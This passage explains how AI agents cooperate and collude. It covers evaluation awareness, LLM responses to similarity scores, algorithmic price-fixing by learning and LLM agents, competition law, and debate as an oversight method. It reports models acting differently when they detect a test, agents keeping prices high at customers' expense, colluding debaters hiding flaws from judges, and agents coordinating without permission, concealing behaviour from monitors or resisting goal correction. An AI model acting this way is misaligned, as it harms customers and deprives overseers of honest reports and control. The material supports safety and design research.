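A model that detects a test may behave the way the tester appears to want. Perrault and Wilder searched 400 responses from each model for any mention that the situation might be an evaluation or simulation.

| Responses that mentioned a test | Baseline | Public choices | Prompt described an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 5% | 29% |

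Only 4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 400 responses mentioned it. These figures are minimums, because most responses in the right-hand column didn't mention being in a simulated evaluation even though the prompt stated it. The figures for the two closed models may also be low partly because outsiders can read so little of their reasoning.

The experiment doesn't show how much the models' awareness of being tested changed their choices, because the evaluation prompt also described their own credits as the reward. That description alone could explain the fall in cooperation. A cleaner comparison would keep the reward the same and change only whether the prompt mentions a test.

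### Cooperating with an agent that thinks alike

An agent may also cooperate because it expects a similar agent to make the same choice. Suppose A's agent believes that B's agent will match its choice with probability *m*, whichever plan it picks. Spreading then gives A an average of 2*m*, because B's agent also spreads with probability *m* and otherwise grabs. Grabbing gives an average of *m* + 3(1 − *m*) = 3 − 2*m*, so spreading is better if *m* is above 3/4.

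This calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence of what its partner will do, an approach called *evidential decision theory*. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its choice causes. It treats its partner's choice as fixed, so grabbing always yields 1 more, and it grabs even if it is certain that the two choices will match.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) avoids the dispute by analysing the firms' decisions instead of the agents'. Each firm submits a program that receives one number, a noisy measure of how much the two programs differ, and spreads if the number is no higher than a threshold. Suppose the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always spread. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, its agent grabs on 20 per cent of nights and B's agent on 10 per cent.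 A gains 0.2 from its own grabbing and loses 0.2 from B's, so it gains nothing overall. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this argument, because A's choice of program affects the number B's agent receives.

In a more complex version of the game, pairs of neural networks that started from random settings generally learned to defect rather than cooperate in this way. When each network was first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. On average, pairs got a little over half of the possible gain, although they quickly unlearned some of the cooperation they had started with.

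### How language models respond to similarity scores

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate when told that their partner thinks like them. Nine models played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma with the depot's payoffs. The prompt stated how similar the partner's decision-making was to the model's own, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

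Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With it, six models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 peaked at 80 per cent similarity, cooperating in 7 of 10 trials, but never cooperated at 100 per cent. Each result comes from only ten trials, so a model that cooperated in all ten might still defect about a quarter of the time.

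The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was self-interested. Nearly all of them tried to maximise their own points, and few mentioned the group's welfare. Many treated the score as the probability *m* that the partner would make the same choice. They usually assumed that a partner who didn't match would grab. Spreading then gives 2*m* and grabbing always gives 1, so spreading is better if *m* is above 1/2, a lower threshold than the earlier 3/4. A few models assumed that a partner who didn't match would do the opposite, as in the earlier calculation. With scores in steps of 10, the first assumption predicts a switch at 60 per cent and the second at 80 per cent.

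The source of the score should matter, because two models can agree about physics and still treat a partner differently. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, expert-level questions or a personality questionnaire. The models behaved much the same whichever test the prompt named. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, a score based on random coin tosses or die rolls worked almost as well as a meaningful one. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score was 100 per cent.

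The researchers also calculated real similarity scores and had the models play using them. One method measured how often two models gave the same answers. In the other, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning and estimated the similarity itself. The table gives average payoffs, where each model gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate.

| Basis of the score | Measured agreement | Models' own estimates |
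|---|---|---|
| Expert-level questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Questions about decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality questionnaire | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |

On the expert-level questions, the models often gave different answers but still rated one another as very similar. These ratings increased cooperation without good grounds for it. If Gemini 3 Flash is told that GPT-5.4 mini is 100 per cent similar, it will probably cooperate while GPT-5.4 mini defects, which leaves Gemini with a payoff of 0. An exploiter could get the same result by inventing a score. Similarity scores therefore seem safe only when a trusted party measures how two agents behave in situations like the one they are about to face.

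### A test protocol

A developer can combine these methods into five tests.

| Test | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| New partners | Add other developers' agents, first as a minority of the group and then as the majority | The agent cooperates with copies but not with willing strangers |
| Exploiters | Add a partner that always grabs and one trained to beat this agent | The agent's owner ends up with less than its fallback |
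| Changed framing | Rename the actions, the partner and the setting, but keep the payoffs and information the same | The agent's choices change |
| Changed stakes | Multiply every payoff by 100, then restore them and raise only the reward for grabbing alone | Cooperation ends after the first change, or earlier than the incentives justify after the second |
| Absolute payoffs | Compare each party's payoff with its own fallback | Any party ends up below its fallback, however high the total |

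The partners should include one that always spreads, which Piche and colleagues used in some of their tests. An agent that takes 3 a night from this partner and leaves it with 0 is an exploiter, even if it cooperates with every partner that can retaliate.

Framing tests should cover the description of the partner as well as the names of the moves. Some of Kundu and colleagues' models cooperated significantly less when the prompt described how different the partner was instead of how similar. The developer should also run versions with and without any mention of a test.

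Results at one level of stakes may not apply at another. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had language models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other player refuses. The models behaved differently, but their choices were predictable given the size of the sum and whether the players were human or AI.

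Suppose the firms at the depot meet again each night with probability 0.8 and the partner plays a grim trigger. An agent that grabs first then loses an average of 4 on later nights, so a self-interested agent should keep spreading until the reward for grabbing alone rises from 3 to above 6. If it grabs when the reward is 4, it probably undervalues future nights. If it still spreads when the reward is 8, it may value the other firm's gains, or it may not be responding to the payoffs at all.

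## Checking whether outsiders pay for the gain

An agent can pass every test in the previous section and still make money for its owner at a stranger's expense. Suppose two shops sell the same goods and have the depot game's payoffs. Cooperating means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting the other shop. The table also shows the customers' gain or loss compared with what they would have if the shops competed.

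| | Seller A | Seller B | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both keep prices high | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

All the figures are in dollars, so we can add them. Customers lose $3, of which $2 goes to the sellers as profit. The other $1 goes to no one, because some customers stop buying goods that were worth more to them than the cost of supply.

If only the two sellers are counted, high prices are a Pareto improvement, just as spreading demand is at the depot. Once customers are counted too, high prices are no longer an improvement, and no side payment could make them one, because the sellers gain 2 and would have to pay customers 3 to compensate them. The sellers' payoffs alone don't show this. Most methods for sustaining cooperation would also help the sellers keep prices high. A grim trigger, for example, does so if the chance of meeting again is at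 least 1/2. Whether cooperation is good therefore depends on which parties are counted.

### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning agents would collude without instructions. Two Q-learning agents repeatedly chose among 15 prices in a simulated market, remembering only the last period's prices. After each period, an agent updated *Q*, its estimate of the long-run profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*:

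new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best *Q* in the next situation).

Here *α* sets the speed of learning, and *δ*, set to 0.95, is the weight on the future. The agents chose at random at first and experimented less over time. They couldn't communicate.

The researchers measured the result as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

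which is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner of both shops would. Across the learning settings they tried, it averaged between 0.7 and 0.9.

High prices can also be a mistake, and economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing price cuts. When one of these agents cut its price, the other punished it by lowering its own price for a while, then gradually returned to the old level. Agents with no memory, which can't punish, priced almost competitively. In about half of the sessions in one setting that the researchers studied closely, neither agent could have earned more by changing its strategy.

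The main weakness is speed. A typical session took 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 2,300 years at one price a day or 19 months at one a minute. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) shows that a newer learning method can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or five weeks at one price a minute. In 36 per cent of the simulations, punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut typically raised profit by only hundredths of a per cent, so a seller had little reason to try one.

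### Language models as price setters

Language models can skip this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in a market like Calvano's. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was an AI system.

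One version of the prompt repeated that profit was the goal, and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopoly's. The demand formula implies that moving from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92 raises the sellers' combined profit by about 23 a period and leaves customers about 39 worse off.

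To find out why the agents avoided low prices, Fish and her co-authors rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agent then set higher prices. Notes in favour of undercutting led it to set lower prices. In theory, telling agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should weaken collusion, but average prices hardly changed (1.685 compared with 1.689).

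In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits were 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A careful merchant might not expect this, because ChatGPT said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

The way a firm connects a model to its prices also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a market in which the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, so sellers have a strong incentive to undercut each other. Of 28 pairings of conventional learning algorithms, 25 ended near the competitive price after ten million periods.

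Language models that were given the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high when competing against copies of themselves. Models that were given only a summary, and chose probabilities for each price every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards competitive prices. When the researchers paired models with different set-ups, one model sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. An auditor who checks only the model and its prompt could therefore miss what determines the price.

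AI systems can also collude by dividing a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the products between them.

### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Most of these experiments involve two sellers, simple demand and nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticises earlier work for using such similar agents, since real sellers differ in their software and their patience. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakened with three or four sellers but remained substantial. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different prompts, both still priced above the competitive level, but the one told about undercutting earned more. A firm would then have a reason to switch to that prompt, which might weaken collusion over time.

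The best-known field evidence comes from the German petrol stations mentioned earlier. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises research finding that margins in places with two competing stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This is what we would expect if the software keeps prices up only when the competitor uses it too. However, stations chose when to adopt it, and the researchers had to infer the dates from changes in pricing behaviour. We also can't tell from the margins whether the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts.

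Other field research suggests that algorithms can raise prices without learning anything. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites work showing that all sellers' prices rise when some adopt faster pricing technology. This is probably because a slow seller gains little from a price cut that a fast rival matches at once.

In the experiments, agents reached high prices without being asked to, and field evidence suggests that pricing software has raised prices in some markets. But nobody has shown that learned punishment caused the increases in real markets. The question is becoming more urgent, since Fish and colleagues report that several airlines and a large Chinese resale platform have adopted generative AI for pricing.

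### What competition law prohibits

American law targets agreements between competitors, whatever tools they use. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department compared the usual case to a wheel. The hub is a shared pricing tool, and the spokes are each competitor's contract to use it. The case depends on whether there is also a rim, an agreement among the competitors themselves. One federal court let a price-fixing case over rental software proceed, while two others dismissed cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged such an agreement.

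The department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, shows which features concern it. RealPage may use only rental data that is at least twelve months old, may not report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The case was civil, and the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* that no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court has let a group of states pursue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords.

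The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025) restricts common pricing algorithms, which it defines as any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone else into adopting its recommendations. The law also makes it easier to sue, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

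Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between competitors. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) allow sellers to feed public data into pricing software, but using a tool that pools commercially sensitive data from several competitors could amount to collusion.

None of these rules clearly covers Calvano's agents, which shared no tool, exchanged no confidential data and agreed to nothing. Two sellers who rent the same language model might be using a common pricing algorithm under California's definition, but they would break the law only if there were also a conspiracy or coercion. European regulators may be able to act under Article 102 instead, which covers abuse by firms that are dominant alone or together. According to White & Case's *European Commission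 softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the Commission concedes in its September 2026 guidelines that enforcement against tacit coordination has been rare, but warns that it may be justified in some situations, such as when firms use algorithms. A designer therefore can't assume that a lawful pricing agent is harmless to customers.

### When opposed objectives are the better design

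Sometimes an outsider benefits because the agents are rivals. Suppose a buyer values a delivery job at 10. Supplier A can do it for 4 and supplier B for 5. If they bid against each other, the price falls to about 5, where B drops out. The buyer gains 5 and A gains 1. If the suppliers instead agree that B will bid high and A will charge 9, the buyer gains 1 and A gains 5, some of which it can pass to B.

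The total is 6 in both cases, so adding up the gains wouldn't reveal the cartel. If the fallback were no purchase at all, the fallback test wouldn't reveal it either, because the buyer still gains 1. The harm appears only when we compare the buyer's gain with what it would have got from competing suppliers. Fish and colleagues saw a similar transfer when language models bid in simulated auctions. The two bidders together kept about 23 per cent of the item's value when the prompt stressed low payments, compared with about 1 per cent when it stressed winning, and the difference came out of the auctioneer's revenue.

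Rivalry can also produce information. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two models to argue for different answers in front of a judge and rewarding only the winner. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Suppose a depot manager asks whether to sign a 60-page power contract. One model argues that the contract will cut costs, and the other points to a clause that doubles the price in winter. The manager then has to read only that clause.

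The theoretical argument for debate is an analogy with computer science. A judge with limited time who hears from one adviser can settle questions whose answers have short proofs that the judge can check. If the judge instead hears from two debaters who both play perfectly, the judge can settle what most computer scientists believe is a much larger class of questions. In a first experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one.

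Later tests with language models gave more mixed results. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent for model judges and from 60 to 88 per cent for human judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the judge had the same information, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

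Debate fails if the debaters collude. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the game is zero-sum, so two models whose only objective is to win cannot both gain from a deal. But suppose each also gains *h* from every debate in which a certain kind of flaw stays hidden, perhaps because both have it. In a single debate, exposing the flaw turns an even chance of winning into a certain win, which raises the expected score by 1, so a model does better to expose it if *h* is below 1. If the same two models expect five debates, and both will expose everything once either does, staying silent throughout is worth 5*h*, so silence is the better choice if *h* is above 0.2. A developer should therefore change the pairings often and avoid using two copies of one model, which are likely to share flaws.

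The choice between shared and opposed objectives depends on where the gain comes from. At the depot, cooperation creates a gain by using the chargers better, and no outsider needs the firms to compete for the peak. The suppliers' agreement only takes money from the buyer, and a deal between debaters leaves the judge uninformed. Designers can ask whether the affected outsiders, if they understood the situation, would pay to stop the agents from cooperating.

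Competition helps outsiders only if they can tell good work from bad. El and Zou trained models to win over an audience that couldn't check their claims, and the models mostly became more misleading. Competition can also be combined with cooperation. For example, suppliers can compete for a job, and the winner can then work with the buyer to do it well.

### Training for teamwork and training for competition

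A developer may not know whether an agent will meet partners or rivals. After several security incidents in which groups of AI agents coordinated without permission, Anderson argued in August 2026 that training for teamwork and training for competition each have a typical failure. Agents trained to work as a team learn to defer to other agents, so they may abandon their own task for the group's. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent contributed to this. Agents trained to compete may learn to exploit others and seek power over them.

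Fixing one failure can cause another. Training an agent to resist manipulation by other agents may also make it resist changes to its current goal, which makes it harder for people to correct. Anderson doubts that adding another model to watch for bad behaviour will help. If the behaviour still earns a high reward, agents may learn to hide it or collude with the monitor.

The evidence for this trade-off is suggestive but thin. Anderson acknowledges that many details of the incidents are unclear, and that it would help to know whether Anthropic, whose agents also coordinated without permission, trains them in the same way. Types of training are also less closely linked to types of failure than Anderson suggests. The price cartels that Claude models formed in Vending-Bench Arena suggest that competitive training can produce collusion too, which makes sense if the aim is profit, because fixing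 prices with a rival often earns more than beating it.

An agent therefore needs to be able to tell when it should cooperate. A developer could train and test it on pairs of tasks that look alike but call for opposite behaviour, such as sharing a charger with another firm's agent and bidding against that agent for a contract. The agent may be colluding if it cooperates in both tasks, and it will waste the depot's power if it competes in both.

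### Three checks

The first check is to measure what outsiders lose. The designer lists everyone who is affected by the agents' actions but has no say in them, such as customers, excluded competitors and neighbours, and estimates each group's loss in money where possible. The insiders' gain should cover these losses. If spreading demand at the depot gives the firms 2 in total but causes the neighbours a loss of 0.5 from night-time noise, the firms can compensate the neighbours and still gain. They need to make the payment, since otherwise the neighbours are worse off.

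The second check is to compare the result with a competitive baseline. In a simulation, the designer can calculate the competitive price or rerun the market with agents that have no memory and so can't punish each other. If prices fall sharply in the rerun, the original agents were probably sustaining them through retaliation. The designer can also force one agent to cut its price for a single period and watch how the others respond. Real markets can't be rerun, but a firm can compare prices before and after it introduces an agent, and compare its market's prices with those in similar markets that have no agents.

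The third check is whether a mechanism helps cartels as much as it helps honest partners. Repeated dealings help both. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which agents learned to charge more when they kept the same trading partner. A marketplace usually decides which parties meet, so it can rematch sellers often while the depot keeps its two firms together. If rematching cuts the sellers' chance of meeting again from 0.8 to 0.4, a grim trigger no longer sustains high prices.

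Other mechanisms have similar uses for a cartel, though some of them can be adjusted to favour honest partners.

| Mechanism | How a cartel could use it | What would favour honest partners |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A shared pricing tool sets every seller's price | The tool gets no confidential data from competitors |
| Contracts | Sellers fine one another for price cuts | A court enforces the contract and can refuse to uphold price-fixing |
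| Readable programs | Each program keeps its price high only if the others' programs do | Regulators can read the programs too |

Contracts enforced automatically by software lose the protection in the middle row, because the software will collect a fine for undercutting just as it would for grabbing the peak. Readable programs may be the riskiest. Calvano and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that pricing algorithms will inevitably end up colluding if each can periodically read the others' code while that code stays unchanged. They doubt that real sellers can read their rivals' algorithms, but a platform that required sellers to publish their agents' code would make it possible.
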